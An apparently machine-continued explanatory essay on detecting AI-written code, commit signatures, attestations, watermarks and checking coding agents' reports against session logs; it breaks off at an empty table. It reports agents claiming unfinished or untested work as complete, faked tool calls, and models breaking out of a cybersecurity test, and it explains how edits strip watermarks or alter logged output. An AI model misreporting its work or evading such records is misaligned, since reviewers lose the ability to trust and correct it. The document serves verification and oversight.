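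Chauhan and Nur's code detector caught 94% of machine-written programs and wrongly flagged 24% of human ones, which gives it a likelihood ratio of about 4. On disguised code like its training data, DroidDetect's corresponding rates were 92% and 2%, a ratio of 46. If 10% of the programs being checked are machine-written, a program flagged by the first detector has a 30% chance of being machine-written, and one flagged by the second has an 84% chance. Chauhan and Nur say that a person must review their detector's results before any decision with serious consequences.

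The same method works for a score without a threshold. Suppose a teacher tests a detector on 200 AI programs and 200 human ones, and 60 of the AI programs but 6 of the human ones score between 0.8 and 0.9. A score in that range has a likelihood ratio of 10. At a base rate of 10%, a program with such a score has a 53% chance of being AI-written, although the detector displays a number above 80%.

Likelihood ratios from separate pieces of evidence can be multiplied only if the errors in that evidence are independent. If two detectors each had a ratio of 3.1 and made independent mistakes, one flag would raise a 10% probability to 26%, and flags from both would raise it to 52%. If both relied on the same cues, the second would flag the same honest students as the first, and the probability would stay at 26%.

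Real detectors make some of the same mistakes. Mount Royal University's *Advisory* (2026) summarises a 2023 study in which Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 essays by non-native English writers. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61% of the essays as AI-generated. If their errors had been independent, all seven would have flagged the same essay in about three cases at most, but they did so in 18.

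Bassett and colleagues make the same objection to teachers who look for typical AI phrases after a detector has flagged a text. The detector may already have used those phrases, and a suspicious teacher is likely to notice them and overlook evidence against AI use. A student's inability to explain her own program is better additional evidence because it doesn't come from the program's style. Bassett and colleagues accept it as strong evidence but insist that a student under investigation has the right to remain silent.

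### Setting a threshold

A common way to choose a threshold is to maximise recall minus the false positive rate. This treats a wrongly flagged person and a missed AI text as equally bad. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, propose a "policy cap" instead, which fixes the highest tolerable rate for one kind of error and then reports the other. For a programming course, the procedure could be:

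1. Decide on the tolerable false positive rate, such as 1%, before looking at any scores.
2. Run the detector on local programs that are known to be human work, and set the threshold so that it flags no more than that share.
3. Check the false positive rate on a second set of human programs.
4. Measure recall at this threshold on AI solutions to the same assignments, and report it alongside the false positive rate.

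The second set is necessary because anyone can find a threshold that flags none of the first.

The human programs need to be local because a threshold that suits one kind of text may not suit another. In Jabarian and Imas's tests on prose, the threshold that maximised recall minus false positives for Pangram, a commercial detector, was 0.002 for restaurant reviews and 1.0 for novels. Another detector, Originality.ai, missed at most 4% of the texts by Claude Opus 4 when each genre had its own threshold, but between 30% and 42% when all genres shared one.

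Programs from before ChatGPT are almost certainly human work, but Bassett and colleagues point out that students may write differently now, partly because they read so much AI text. Recent programs from supervised sessions avoid this problem.

A small test can't establish a low false positive rate. If a detector's true rate is 1%, the chance that it flags none of *n* human-written programs is 0.99 to the power of *n*, which first falls below 5% when *n* is 299. The next table shows how many programs a teacher must test to conclude, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below 1%.

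| Human programs wrongly flagged | Human programs needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 299 |
| 1 | 473 |
| 2 | 628 |
| 3 | 773 |

If a detector flags none of 20 human-written programs, that only shows that its false positive rate is probably below 14%. Showing that the rate is probably below 1% takes 299 programs with none flagged, and even that may be too few in practice. A detector with a true rate of 0.5% has only a 22% chance of flagging none of the 299, so a good detector would often fail the test. Several programs by one student also provide less evidence than the same number by different students, because a detector that misjudges that student's style may flag them all.

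The teacher needs to test the detector again whenever the models or the detector change. Guidance from the University of Kentucky warns that how well detectors work often changes in much less than a semester. A new model affects recall first, since the false positive rate depends only on human work. A new version of the detector can change both, so the teacher has to repeat the whole procedure.

### Estimating how much code AI wrote

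A detector that is too unreliable to judge one student can still help to estimate how much of a large collection AI wrote. The flagged share consists of correctly flagged AI programs and wrongly flagged human ones. Solving for the true share gives:

true share = (flagged share − false positive rate) / (recall − false positive rate)

In the first example, the checker flagged 267 of 1,000 submissions. The formula gives (0.267 − 0.22) / (0.69 − 0.22), or 10%, which is correct even though three quarters of her flags were wrong.

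The formula also weakens Bassett and colleagues' claim that the base rate is unknowable. Their detector would flag about 19 papers in the first of their three cases, 99 in the second and 277 in the third, so counting the flags would reveal which case applied. In a class of 30, though, one flag more or less changes the estimated base rate by almost four percentage points.

A larger collection reduces this random variation but does not correct a wrong estimate of the detector's error rate. This is why the AI share of Yu's 44,258 submissions could be anywhere from almost zero to 27%.

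In *Who is using AI to code?* (2026), Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues applied this correction to more than 30 million GitHub commits by 160,097 developers. They trained a classifier on human-written Python functions and AI versions of the same functions. To make each AI version, one model described what the human function did and another wrote new code from the description. The researchers then measured the classifier's error rates on labelled functions and used those rates to correct the share of code flagged as AI-generated.

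Researchers at the Complexity Science Hub estimate that AI wrote 29% of new Python functions in the United States. The institute's summary, *AI is already writing almost one-third of new software code*, puts the share at about 5% in 2022 and nearly 30% at the end of 2024. For early 2025, it gives 24% for France, 23% for Germany, 20% for India, 15% for Russia and 12% for China. The data ends there, so we can infer little from it about the share now that coding agents are common.

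The estimates depend on whether the measured error rates also apply to real commits. The AI examples came from three OpenAI models. If the classifier was worse at recognising other models' code, the true share was higher than 29%. If it wrongly flagged recent human code more often than the older code in its tests, the true share was lower.

The rise since 2022 is more certain than the level in any year, because an error in the false positive rate shifts every year's estimate by a similar amount. Comparisons between countries are less certain, since developers in different countries may use different models. None of these figures shows which functions AI wrote. The 29% figure is at most a reasonable starting probability that AI wrote a given American Python function from that period.

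### How universities treat detector scores

Several universities stopped using AI detectors in 2025 and 2026, mostly because of problems with essays. The Cape Times' *UCT discontinues AI detection tools, including Turnitin's AI Score* (2025) reports that the University of Cape Town announced in July 2025 that it would drop them, and that its deputy vice-chancellor called them unreliable. The University of Waterloo's *Discontinuing use of AI detection functionality in Turnitin* (2025) cites research on unreliability and on bias against students whose first language is not English. Mount Royal University's working group on AI in teaching advised against detectors in August 2026, noting that Turnitin, which sells the most widely discussed detector, says a score should not be the sole basis for action against a student.

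Washington State University cancelled its contract for Turnitin's detector in February 2026. In *Cancellation of Turnitin AI Detection software and the Use of AI Detectors*, the vice provost, Davis (2026), calculates that a 1% false positive rate on the 148,547 assessments from autumn 2024 would mean about 1,485 wrong flags. This assumes that students wrote nearly all of the work themselves. Davis doesn't give the total number of flags, so readers can't work out what share of them was wrong.

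Davis also reports that 33% of the university's hearings on AI use between 2023 and 2025 ended in a finding of "not responsible" because a detector's result was the only evidence. Instructors were therefore bringing cases on a score alone, though the findings don't prove that all those students were innocent. Some staff objected to losing the tool in the middle of a semester. One complaint, in the WSU Faculty Senate's *Turnitin AI Detection Cancellation and Faculty Support for Identifying Unauthorized AI Use* (2025–26), was that some courses can't easily replace written assignments with supervised ones.

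The best-documented wrongful accusations come from Australian Catholic University. *University wrongly accuses students of using artificial intelligence to cheat* (Bergin, 2025) describes internal documents that record nearly 6,000 misconduct referrals in 2024, about 90% of them related to AI. The university calls these figures "substantially overstated", but says it dismissed about a quarter of all referrals. One nursing student waited six months to be cleared. Her transcript read "results withheld" while she was applying for graduate jobs, and she believes this kept her from getting one. The university stopped using Turnitin's detector in March 2025.

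In January 2026, a New York court overturned Adelphi University's finding against a student and ordered the university to clear his record (Marber, 2026, *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ*). Turnitin had given his essay an AI score of 100%, but two other detectors that his parents tried had found no AI writing. The judge found that a later email from the professor undermined the charge, that the university had ignored the other two results, and that the same official had decided both the case and the appeal. She did not rule on whether AI detectors are reliable in general.

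In a similar dispute in 2025, a computer science course at Yale told students to admit to using AI on their problem sets. According to the Yale Daily News (2025), those who didn't admit it but were later identified would get a zero for each affected set and would probably not receive a final grade that semester. Three students told the newspaper they had not used AI. Such terms make a confession weaker evidence, because an innocent student who expects the investigation to go against her also has a reason to confess.

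Some students now protect themselves by recording their screens for hours while they do their homework, as The Star's *A new headache for honest students* (2025) describes.

### Low error rates and the people they leave out

Defenders of detectors have better evidence than they did a few years ago. In *Pangram is good*, Wheeler (2026) agrees with Bassett and colleagues that nobody knows the base rate in real use, but draws the opposite conclusion. He argues that users should therefore ignore overall accuracy and judge a detector by its false positive and false negative rates, and that Pangram's false positive rate appears to be very low.

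Independent tests on prose support him. Jabarian and Imas tested Pangram on six genres, with a separate threshold for each. It wrongly flagged less than 1% of the human texts in every genre, and none of the novels or résumés. They also report that, with false positives capped at 0.01%, it missed only about 1% of the texts from most models. But they had only 1,992 human texts, so a detector that flagged none of them could still have a false-positive rate of 0.15%, 15 times the cap.

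The research group Epoch AI tested the June 2026 versions of three detectors on 495 passages by 99 established authors, all written before ChatGPT. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of them, and Originality.ai flagged 19. If the passages were independent, zero flags would put a detector's false positive rate below about 0.6%. The evidence is somewhat weaker because five passages came from each author.

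The same detectors caught almost all AI texts written from a basic prompt. When a model imitated an author's style from five sample passages, the detectors missed 10% to 18% of its texts, and about a quarter or more of the scientific ones. A low score is therefore weak evidence of human authorship if the writer had a reason to avoid detection.

Neither test shows how often these detectors wrongly flag students who write in a second language. In Liang and colleagues' study, the detectors flagged 61% of the essays by non-native writers but almost none of those by American eighth-graders. *AI detectors and the fairness gap*, from the British higher-education think tank HEPI, attributes this difference to the narrower range of words and sentence patterns that people tend to use when writing carefully in a second language, which makes their texts more predictable.

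Those detectors date from 2023, so the 61% can't be applied to current ones. But a detector with an overall false positive rate of 1% could still wrongly flag 10% of a group that makes up a tenth of the students, if it wrongly flagged nobody else. So a university needs to measure the rate separately for such groups. Another HEPI article, *Catching the wrong students*, asks universities to stop using detection as primary evidence until independent researchers have validated the tools.

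Pangram's *Myths and Misconceptions about AI Detection* says that the tool doesn't itself accuse anyone, and recommends that teachers state clearly which kinds of AI help they allow. This is reasonable advice, but teachers still have to decide what a flag justifies. The low error rates also come from tests on prose, so a teacher or reviewer would have to measure them again on code before using them as a guide there.

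### When the work comes from an agent

Bayes' rule applies to agents in the same way, but the consequences of the two errors are different. If a university considers it 20 times worse to punish an innocent student than to miss a guilty one, it should punish only when the probability of guilt is above 20/21, or about 95%. A result from a detector with a likelihood ratio of 3 can't justify punishment unless the student was already very likely to be guilty.

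A wrong flag on an agent's pull request usually takes up only a reviewer's time. If an extra check takes 15 minutes and would prevent a problem that takes five hours to repair, it is worth doing when the probability of the problem is above 15/300, or 5%. Jabarian and Imas's advice to lower the threshold when misses do more harm therefore suits most reviews of agents' work. But if the pull request comes from a person's account and the project bans AI code, acting on a flag means accusing that person, and the reviewer should be as cautious as a teacher who suspects a student of cheating.

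If a pull request carries an agent's label and the reviewer is 99% sure that a machine wrote it, a detector's flag with a likelihood ratio of 3 raises that probability only to 99.7%. The reviewer can be much less sure that the agent's report is accurate, because Yang and colleagues found false or unsupported claims in 37% of the reports they checked.

Suppose the reviewer has a test for such claims with the same error rates as the teachers in the first example. A flag would raise the probability of a false or unsupported claim from 37% to 65%, which is good reason to look further. Without a flag, the probability would still be 19%, so she would need to check the report on a high-stakes change either way.

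## Records kept while the work is done

Some questions that can't be answered from the finished code are easy to answer from a record of how it was made. In the chardet case, session transcripts recorded file reads that no similarity score could have shown. But someone has to start the record before there is a dispute, and it is only as reliable as the person or system that keeps it.

### Recording how students work

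The easiest record to keep of a student's work is its edit history, the series of saved versions of her program. Version-control tools such as Git store every version she commits. If 120 working lines appear between two versions saved a minute apart, she probably pasted them, though she may have written them herself in another editor. A history of small steps is weak evidence of honest work, because a student can add a finished program piece by piece, and Git lets her set the date of each version.

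A keystroke log records every insertion and deletion with its time, so it also covers what happens between saves. Suppose a finished program has 3,000 characters. A student who composed it might have typed 5,000 characters and deleted 2,000, while one who copied it from her phone might have typed 3,100 in order from top to bottom and deleted 100. Pasting is immediately visible in the log, and careless copying is fairly easy to detect. The log is less useful against a student who adds false starts on purpose, or who uses software that types out a finished text with pauses and corrections.

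Keystroke logs are harder to collect than edit histories, because every student has to work in an editor that records keystrokes. They also reveal more than the teacher needs. Longi, Leinonen and colleagues found in *Identification of Programmers from Typing Patterns* (2015) that they could identify students by the timing of their keystrokes, with accuracy that depended on the amount of data. Such identification could expose someone who typed another student's homework, but the researchers warned that it also raises privacy concerns.

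Oral questioning tests whether a student understands her program, which is not quite the same as whether she wrote it. If she can't explain why a loop stops where it does, a model may have written the program, or she may have written it herself three weeks ago and be nervous. A student who studied a generated program the night before may explain it well.

The main drawback of questioning students is the time it takes the teacher. In a course of 350 students, ten minutes each adds up to 58 hours per assignment. Questioning a random tenth of the class for each assignment takes about six hours. A student who has a model write all ten of her assignments has a 65% chance of being questioned at least once, but one who does it for a single assignment has a 10% chance of being questioned about it.

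### Labels that agents add themselves

Agents are easier to record than students because they already work through software that can log each step. However, the only trace that normally reaches the repository is a label. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) lists lines such as "Generated by: Claude", in addition to the bot accounts and co-author credits already described, and notes that some agents add no label. Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026) note in *Agentic Much?* that developers can switch off all of these labels in a configuration file.

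Commits can also lack an AI label when nobody is trying to hide anything. Lu, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\*=RE*, had agents write a computer-checked proof of 126,367 lines. Models generated all 2,778 commits in the repository, but only 788 (28.4%) name an agent. Agents made 464 of these from their own accounts, and the other 324 credit an agent as co-author. The remaining 1,990 look like human work. In the early months, the agents ran on the researchers' computers and committed under whatever name Git was already set to use. The team gave the agents separate identities only later.

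In a project that was open about using agents, the labels identified 28.4% of the commits written by a model. Nothing in the other 1,990 commits shows that a model wrote them, and we know that one did only because the team disclosed it.

Codex works through the developer's own account, and fewer than 2% of its commits carry any marker, according to *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026). In *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, Khosravani and Mockus (2026) searched more than 180 million repositories for four signs of agents: their accounts, lines in commit messages, additions to authors' names, and configuration files. In data up to autumn 2025, they found 850,157 commits by Claude Code. Searching only for Claude's own account would have found 28,154 of them, or 3.3%.

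They also compared their counts with Li and colleagues' collection of agents' pull requests, which runs to July 2025:

| Agent | Labelled pull requests | Labelled commits |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 814,522 | 843 |
| GitHub Copilot | 50,447 | 1,127,201 |
| Cursor | 32,941 | 0 |
| Devin | 29,744 | 215,998 |
| Claude Code | 5,137 | 850,157 |

Khosravani and Mockus attribute these gaps to how developers use the agents, and the slightly different periods can't explain gaps this large. Codex's name often disappears when a project combines a pull request's commits, whereas Claude Code usually commits directly. A maintainer who checks only one of the two places will miss most of some agents' work.

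Existing labels are mostly correct. When Khosravani and Mockus checked samples by hand, all 184 commits from agents' own accounts were genuine. Matches based on commit messages were right 75% of the time in the 2025 data and 90.5% in the 2026 data, an increase due partly to improved search terms. A label is therefore good evidence that an agent took part, unless someone had a reason to add a false one. A missing label is very weak evidence that no agent was involved, because it depends on how someone chose to set up the agent, and a reviewer has to trust that person.

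### What a signed commit proves

Anyone can type any name as the author of a commit. A signature is harder to fake because the committer's software calculates it from the contents of the commit and a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can then check that the holder of the secret key signed exactly those contents.

In *Claimed or Attested?*, Mockus (2026) found signatures on 17.59% of 5.87 billion public commits. Most of the authors with signed commits had not signed anything themselves. When someone edits a file or merges a change on GitHub's website, GitHub signs the commit with its own key, and it has used that one key to sign commits under 30.4 million author names. Only 0.74% of all authors had commits signed with a key that appeared to be personal.

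Even these keys don't always belong to one person. Mockus examined 86,929 keys that had signed commits under exactly two names. For about a quarter of them, the names and email addresses had nothing in common, and he concluded that two people were sharing the key.

If a developer's computer signs commits automatically, it will also sign those that an agent makes from her terminal, just as Lu and colleagues' computers put their owners' names on the agents' work. The signature proves that her key signed the code and that nobody has changed it since, but not that she wrote the code or even read it. A reviewer who relies on the signature is trusting the developer to control what her key signs, or GitHub to have checked who was logged in.

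### How an attestation works

An attestation is a signed statement about how a piece of software was produced, so it can cover much more than a signed commit. The usual format is called in-toto. SLSA, a set of security rules for the software supply chain, uses it to record how a program was built. Suppose a build service turns the source code of an app into a file that users download. Its attestation would have four main parts:

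1. The subject names the file and gives its digest, a long number calculated from the contents. Changing a single character of the file changes the digest.
2. The predicate type states what kind of claims follow, in this case claims about a build.
3. The predicate contains the claims, such as which version of the source code the service used and which instructions it followed.
4. An envelope around the whole statement carries the signature, which shows which key signed it.

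A user checks that the signature belongs to a build service she trusts, then calculates the digest of her copy of the file and compares it with the one in the subject. The digests will differ if someone replaced the file after the build. If they match, she can read the claims about the build.

She still has to trust the build service to describe its own work accurately. The attestation also doesn't show who wrote the source code, because the service only received it.

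### Extending attestations to agents' sessions

In October 2026, Kainan and Hershman, in *Agentic process evidence*, proposed using the same format to link a commit to the agent sessions that produced it. Both work for JFrog, which sells software for storing and distributing programs. They describe a design and don't report using it in practice. In their main example, a developer called Ada has an agent limit how often customers can send orders to a web service. The signed record includes:

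| Field | Value in the example |
|---|---|
| Subject | Commit bf02510 in a repository called "orders" |
| Software that ran the agent | Cursor 3.5.33 |
| Model | Claude Opus 4.8, with the exact version |
| Tools | One for reading files, one for writing them and one for listing the service's addresses |
| Session logs | Three logs, each with its location and digest |
| Task | Ticket FIN-3678 |
| Accountable owner | Ada |
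| Human reviewer | Ada |
| Result | Completed |

Before the repository accepts the commit, an automatic check would verify the signature, match the subject to the commit, and fetch each log to compare its digest with the one in the record. It would then apply the project's rules, for instance that the model is on an approved list and the record names a human reviewer. If the record is missing, the check would block the commit. Altering a log afterwards changes its digest, so it no longer matches the record. If someone deletes a log, the record still proves that it existed, but nobody can read what it contained.

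This record would pass a rule that requires human review, even though the reviewer also directed the agent. A project that wants a second person to look at the code would have to require a reviewer other than the owner. It would also have to require the names of the model and tools, which the proposed format makes optional.

The example also shows, apparently by accident, that a signature is little evidence that a record is true. The session took place on 8 April 2026, but the name of the model version ends in what looks like the date 1 July 2026. In the first log, the agent reports that it added the limit in a new file, but the digest recorded after it wrote the file is that of an empty file. These are placeholder values in an illustration, but a real record with the same contradictions would still have a valid signature, and someone would notice them only by comparing the entries.

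Kainan and Hershman say that a valid signature does not show that the record is complete or true. The critical component is the collector, the software that captures the session and passes it on for signing. A session that never reaches the collector is missing from the record. The agent therefore must not have access to the logs or the signing key.

They have good reason to insist on this. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a cybersecurity test and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. Kainan and Hershman cite an independent review that found faked tool calls in about 7% of the transcripts it examined. Signing such a transcript would only preserve the faked calls. If the collector is trustworthy, the log is good evidence of what the agent did, but someone still has to compare it with the agent's report.

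### How much did people guide the search?

Such records could settle disputes over how a scientific discovery was made. In September 2026, Anthropic said that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence system behind a widely used gene-editing tool. *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (CNN, October 2026) reports the objections of Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did his doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen. He called the result "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that a team there had shared with Claude. He did not allege deliberate copying, but thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested.

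The enzyme system would be the same whether the agents chose where to look or a scientist told them, so examining it can't settle which happened. The logs would contain the instructions people gave, the times they gave them and the first appearance of the enzyme system. Anthropic's account would be much stronger if the first prompt asked only for unusual enzymes and nobody intervened before the discovery, while Mestre's would be much stronger if a person had told the agents which family of genes to examine.

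Even complete logs would not record why a scientist wrote a prompt or what a model learned in training. A scientist who had already heard of the idea could have steered the model toward it in her first prompt. According to The New York Times' *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (September 2026), Anthropic said that Claude was not trained on users' transcripts and that its biology team cannot access them. Checking these claims would require records of the training data and of who opened the transcripts.

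Anthropic ran the agents and is also a party to the dispute, so outsiders would need some assurance that its logs were complete. If Anthropic had signed and published digests of the logs during the search, that would rule out later editing, but there could still have been an earlier search that nobody recorded. An independent reviewer could check Anthropic's computing records for such a search.

### Proving which model ran

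The software that ran the agent supplies the model's name in a session record, so the name is not independent evidence of which model ran. Some processors can provide stronger evidence, because they have a protected area for running programs and a secret key that the manufacturer built in. When a provider loads a model there, the processor calculates a digest of the software and signs it with the key. If that software also calculates a digest of the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), a customer can check that her answers came from that exact model. This check would detect the substitution of a cheaper model, which statistical tests can miss when it happens in only a few requests.

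For a closed model, the customer can't calculate the digest herself, so the developer has to publish it. She can then confirm that the model is the one the developer named and that it hasn't changed since yesterday, but she can't learn from the digest how the developer trained it.

She also has to trust the manufacturer and the physical security of the machine. In 2025, researchers used an attack called TEE.fail to extract signing keys from processors they had physical access to. The provider whose honesty is in question usually has such access.

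Proving that a model ran does not prove that it wrote a particular commit, because the agent may have used a second model elsewhere or a developer may have rewritten the answer. Kainan and Hershman describe TRACE, a draft format that records the model's identity, a measurement of the running software and a digest of the tool calls, but does not link them to the resulting commit. A reviewer would need records of both the model's run and how the commit was made, with the session log containing the signed answers from the hardware.

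### Watermarks in code

All these records can become separated from the code, for example when someone copies a function into another project. A watermark is part of the code itself, so it is copied too. To add one, the provider uses a secret key to make the model favour certain choices as it writes the code, and later uses the same key to look for the resulting pattern.

Suresh, Ugare and colleagues (2024), in *Is The Watermarking Of LLM-Generated Code Robust?*, tested two versions of the best-known method. Before the model chooses each token, the key selects part of its vocabulary, such as a quarter, as the "green list". The provider then raises the probabilities of the green tokens. A detector with the key counts how many tokens in a text are green and calculates:

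z = (G − γT) / √(T × γ × (1 − γ))

Here T is the number of tokens, G is the number of green ones and γ is the share of the vocabulary on the green list. Without a watermark, z is close to zero. The detector flags a text if z is above a threshold, such as 3.

Syntax leaves few free choices in code, which weakens both watermarks and tests of predictability. Suppose a text has 100 tokens, a quarter of the vocabulary is green, and the watermark makes 60% of the freely chosen tokens green. Without the watermark, about 25 of the tokens would be green.

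| Tokens with a free choice | Green tokens expected | z |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 60 | 8.1 |
| 20 of 100, with syntax dictating the rest | 32 | 1.6 |

In the second row, about 20 of the 80 dictated tokens are green by chance, and the free choices add 12 more. The provider can't simply strengthen the watermark, because forcing a green token where the syntax requires another one breaks the program. A longer program raises z, but only with the square root of the length. z would be 2.3 at 200 tokens and would pass the threshold of 3 only at about 350.

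Length is also a problem for ordinary text. *Watermarking* (2026) examines a code of practice that sets 200 tokens as the benchmark for applying a watermark. In a simulation, edited text of about that length could be too short for a firm conclusion, and many bug fixes are shorter than that.

Suresh and colleagues found that the method caught fewer than 30% of single Python functions of about 100 tokens, so they tested three functions at a time. Llama-7B wrote the functions, and the researchers then made five small edits that left the program's behaviour essentially unchanged. The first method in the table uses the preceding tokens to make a new green list for each token, and the second always uses the same list.

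| Edits | Caught with changing lists | Caught with one fixed list |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79% | 76% |
| Renamed variables | 57% | 20% |
| Added `print` lines | 58% | 32% |
| Added code that never runs | 38% | 1% |
| Added error handling | 22% | 11% |

The fixed list was supposed to withstand editing better, but it did worse in these tests. The models are old, but any developer or formatting tool might make the same edits for reasons unrelated to watermarks.

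Newer methods put the mark in parts of the code where the model has more choice. *PromptMark* (Fahad, Fuad and Sakib, 2026) uses only a prompt, so it also works with closed models. The prompt tells the model to start names and comments with letters from a secret list. With Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4, the detector's AUC was between about 0.90 and 0.98, and around 90% of the programs worked correctly. However, the mark would probably disappear if someone renamed the variables and deleted the comments.

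*RoCoMark* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a watermark designed to survive rewriting by a model. The system hides a message in finished code by choosing among equivalent forms of syntax and among variable names. The researchers trained it against a model that kept generating new kinds of rewrites.

After five models, including GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, rewrote the code, the detector's AUC was 0.74. The system recovered 75.3% of the message's bits, compared with 50% for guessing. If the errors are independent, a four-bit message, enough to distinguish 16 owners, would survive intact about a third of the time. Zhang and colleagues report that earlier methods did worse, which means that anyone with access to a current model can remove most watermarks from code. *SynMark* (2026), another proposal, is also motivated by the difficulty of tracing code after changes that preserve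 its behaviour.

A watermark that survives is strong evidence that the code came from a system using the watermark's key. The reviewer has to trust the provider to keep the key secret, because anyone who has it can mark other code. The watermark doesn't show who prompted the model or what else happened in the session. If the reviewer finds no watermark, the code may have been written by a person or by a model that doesn't add one, or a rewrite may have removed the watermark.

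### Marks in an agent's actions

A session log can also carry a watermark. *TrajMark* (Zeng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for published logs that have no signature. It hides two kinds of mark in the agent's visible actions, one to identify the system that ran the agent and the other to reveal later changes to the log.

The first is a six-bit number, enough to distinguish 64 systems. Agents read many files, and they can often read a file in more than one way, such as in full or only in part. Suppose the key links the file `parser.py` to the first and fourth bits of the number. The agent reads the whole file if the two bits are equal and only part of it if they differ. The way the agent reads each file therefore gives one clue about the number, and six independent clues are enough to calculate it. One session may not yield enough clues, so the detector combines those from several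 sessions.

For the second kind, the system inserts extra read-only actions, called seals, between the agent's own actions. The key and the preceding actions determine which action is used as the seal. If someone later deletes or replaces one of those preceding actions, the seal no longer matches, and the mismatch indicates roughly where the change was.

Zeng and colleagues tried this with three agent frameworks and three models. The detector recovered the right number from all 27 groups of unedited sessions. It caught 95.5% to 100% of single edits to the protected parts of the logs. The agents solved 26.9% of their tasks with the marks and 26.3% without them, so the marks did not noticeably harm their work.

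For important steps such as edits and test runs, the seals protect the order, the type of action and the file name, but not the full commands or the output. Someone could therefore rewrite the recorded output of a failed test without breaking a seal.

The marks also can't reveal dishonesty by whoever runs the agent, because anyone with the key can create a valid mark for any system. Zeng and colleagues recommend signed logs wherever a trusted logger is available, and offer their method for logs that reach the reader unsigned.

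## Checking an agent's report against what it did

An agent's report on a session can be false even if the session log is complete and unaltered. Style detection can't show which reports are false, because the same agent writes both the true and the false ones. If a classifier correctly attributes the sentence "All tests pass" to Claude Code, the reviewer still doesn't know whether the tests passed.

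The wording of an agent's report gives a weak hint about whether the report is true. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) studied agents that handled simulated customer-service requests and sometimes reported refunds or bookings they had never made. A simple classifier based on the words of the closing message distinguished these runs from successful ones with an AUC of 0.83. The AUC was at most 0.70 when Advani trained the classifier on airline requests and tested it on retail ones, or the reverse. When the classifier flagged the most suspicious 10% of runs, half of the flags were wrong. Such a classifier can help a reviewer choose which reports to check first, but the reviewer still has to compare each report with the log.

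### Checking one claim at a time

A report usually contains several claims, and some may be true while others are false. The reviewer can check them in five steps:

1. Split the report into claims that can each be true or false independently.
2. For each claim, find the log entry that would support it, and read the recorded result as well as the command.
3. Check that this evidence concerns the same version of the code and covers as much as the claim does.
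4. Rerun whatever can be rerun, using the submitted version.
5. Mark the claim as supported, contradicted or unsupported. An unsupported claim goes further than the evidence does, but it may still be true.

Software can help with the second step. *LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) describes a system that turns a session log into a graph linking each claim to the actions, files and checks behind it.

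Suppose an agent fixes a crash that occurs when a date is missing. It reports: "I added a check for missing dates to the parser and updated all three functions that call it. All tests pass." The log contains these steps:

| Step | Action | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Search for functions that call the parser | Three, in `import.py`, `report.py` and `export.py` |
| 2 | Edit `parser.py` to add the check | Succeeded |
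| 3 | Edit `import.py` and `report.py` | Succeeded |
| 4 | Run the whole test suite | All 212 tests passed |
| 5 | Edit `parser.py` to return a different value for missing dates | Succeeded |

The reviewer's first pass gives three different verdicts:

| Claim | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The agent added a check for missing dates | Steps 2 and 5 succeeded, and the check is in the submitted code | Supported |
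| It updated all three functions | Step 1 found three, but the agent edited only two | Contradicted |
| All tests pass | The only test run came before the last edit | Unsupported |

The agent did run the tests, and the result was correct for the code at that point. But it then changed the parser again, and nobody has tested the version it handed in, so the reviewer runs the whole suite on that version. If any test fails, she marks the claim as contradicted. If they all pass, she can mark it as supported on the evidence of her own run, but the agent still had not tested that version when it made the claim.

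Claims of success deserve the most attention. *AgentSWE* (2026), which had coding agents build and improve other agents, found that the records contradicted nine of the final reports, and in all nine the agent claimed that the work was complete. Four of the nine made this claim about code that had never run in its final form, as in the example. The records contradicted none of the 21 reports in which agents admitted partial completion or failure, but with so few reports, the true error rate could still be as high as 13%.

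### Evidence that doesn't fit the claim

An agent's evidence is often genuine but comes from the wrong version of the code. Yang and colleagues describe an agent that pushed a fix and reported that production was "deployed and healthy". The health check had passed, but it ran against an older version, and the new one had not yet started. Another agent reported that its fix was "already on that PR", although the project had merged the pull request more than an hour before the fix existed.

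In other cases, an agent's evidence is too limited to support its claim. One agent tested a rebuilt plugin by itself, with a stand-in for the service it normally connects to. The plugin started in 19 milliseconds, and the agent assured the user that it would start normally. When the user tried the plugin, it still hung. An accurate report would have given the result of the standalone test and said that nobody had yet tried the plugin in the real program.

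Agents can also misread a result after filtering out part of it. One agent ran a code checker, kept only the output lines containing "Checked", and reported "All clean". The remaining line showed only that the check had finished, and a later run found a formatting error. A reviewer should ask for the full output.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* advises checking an agent's claim against evidence from the system the claim is about. For example, to check a claim that an agent has restructured a database, the reviewer would inspect the resulting structure and run a test on an isolated database. The agent's report of "done" may match what it last saw and still be wrong about the project's current state.

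Software can automatically detect when evidence is about an old version of the code. *Assay* (Tiwari, Vass and Singh, 2026) attaches to each claim a hash of the code it covers and of everything that code depends on. If the hash changes, *Assay* marks the claim as out of date. In the example, the edit in step 5 would invalidate the test result, but an edit to a separate tool that the tested code doesn't use would not.

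Tiwari and colleagues compared this method with two simpler ones by simulating random edits to four parts of each of five public projects. Their method required repeating 8% to 82% of the checks, depending on how interconnected the project's parts were. Attaching each claim to the whole project would require repeating all of the checks, while attaching it only to the part it names would miss 23% to 68% of the outdated claims. Their method can also miss some outdated claims, because it finds most dependencies by simple text matching and may overlook unusual ones.

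### How often real reports are wrong

Yang and colleagues found that 37% of work reports contained a false or unsupported claim. They counted a claim as unfaithful only if the records contradicted it or it clearly went beyond what the records established, and a missing test alone was not enough. Of the 162 reports with such a claim, 62 had one, 43 had two and 57 had at least three. The reports came from developers who had agreed to publish their sessions, so the rate in private company projects may differ.

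To find out what kinds of claim go wrong, Yang and colleagues used a separate set of 339 claims that agents had admitted were wrong after users challenged them.

| Kind of error | Share of claims | What a reviewer should ask |
|---|---|---|
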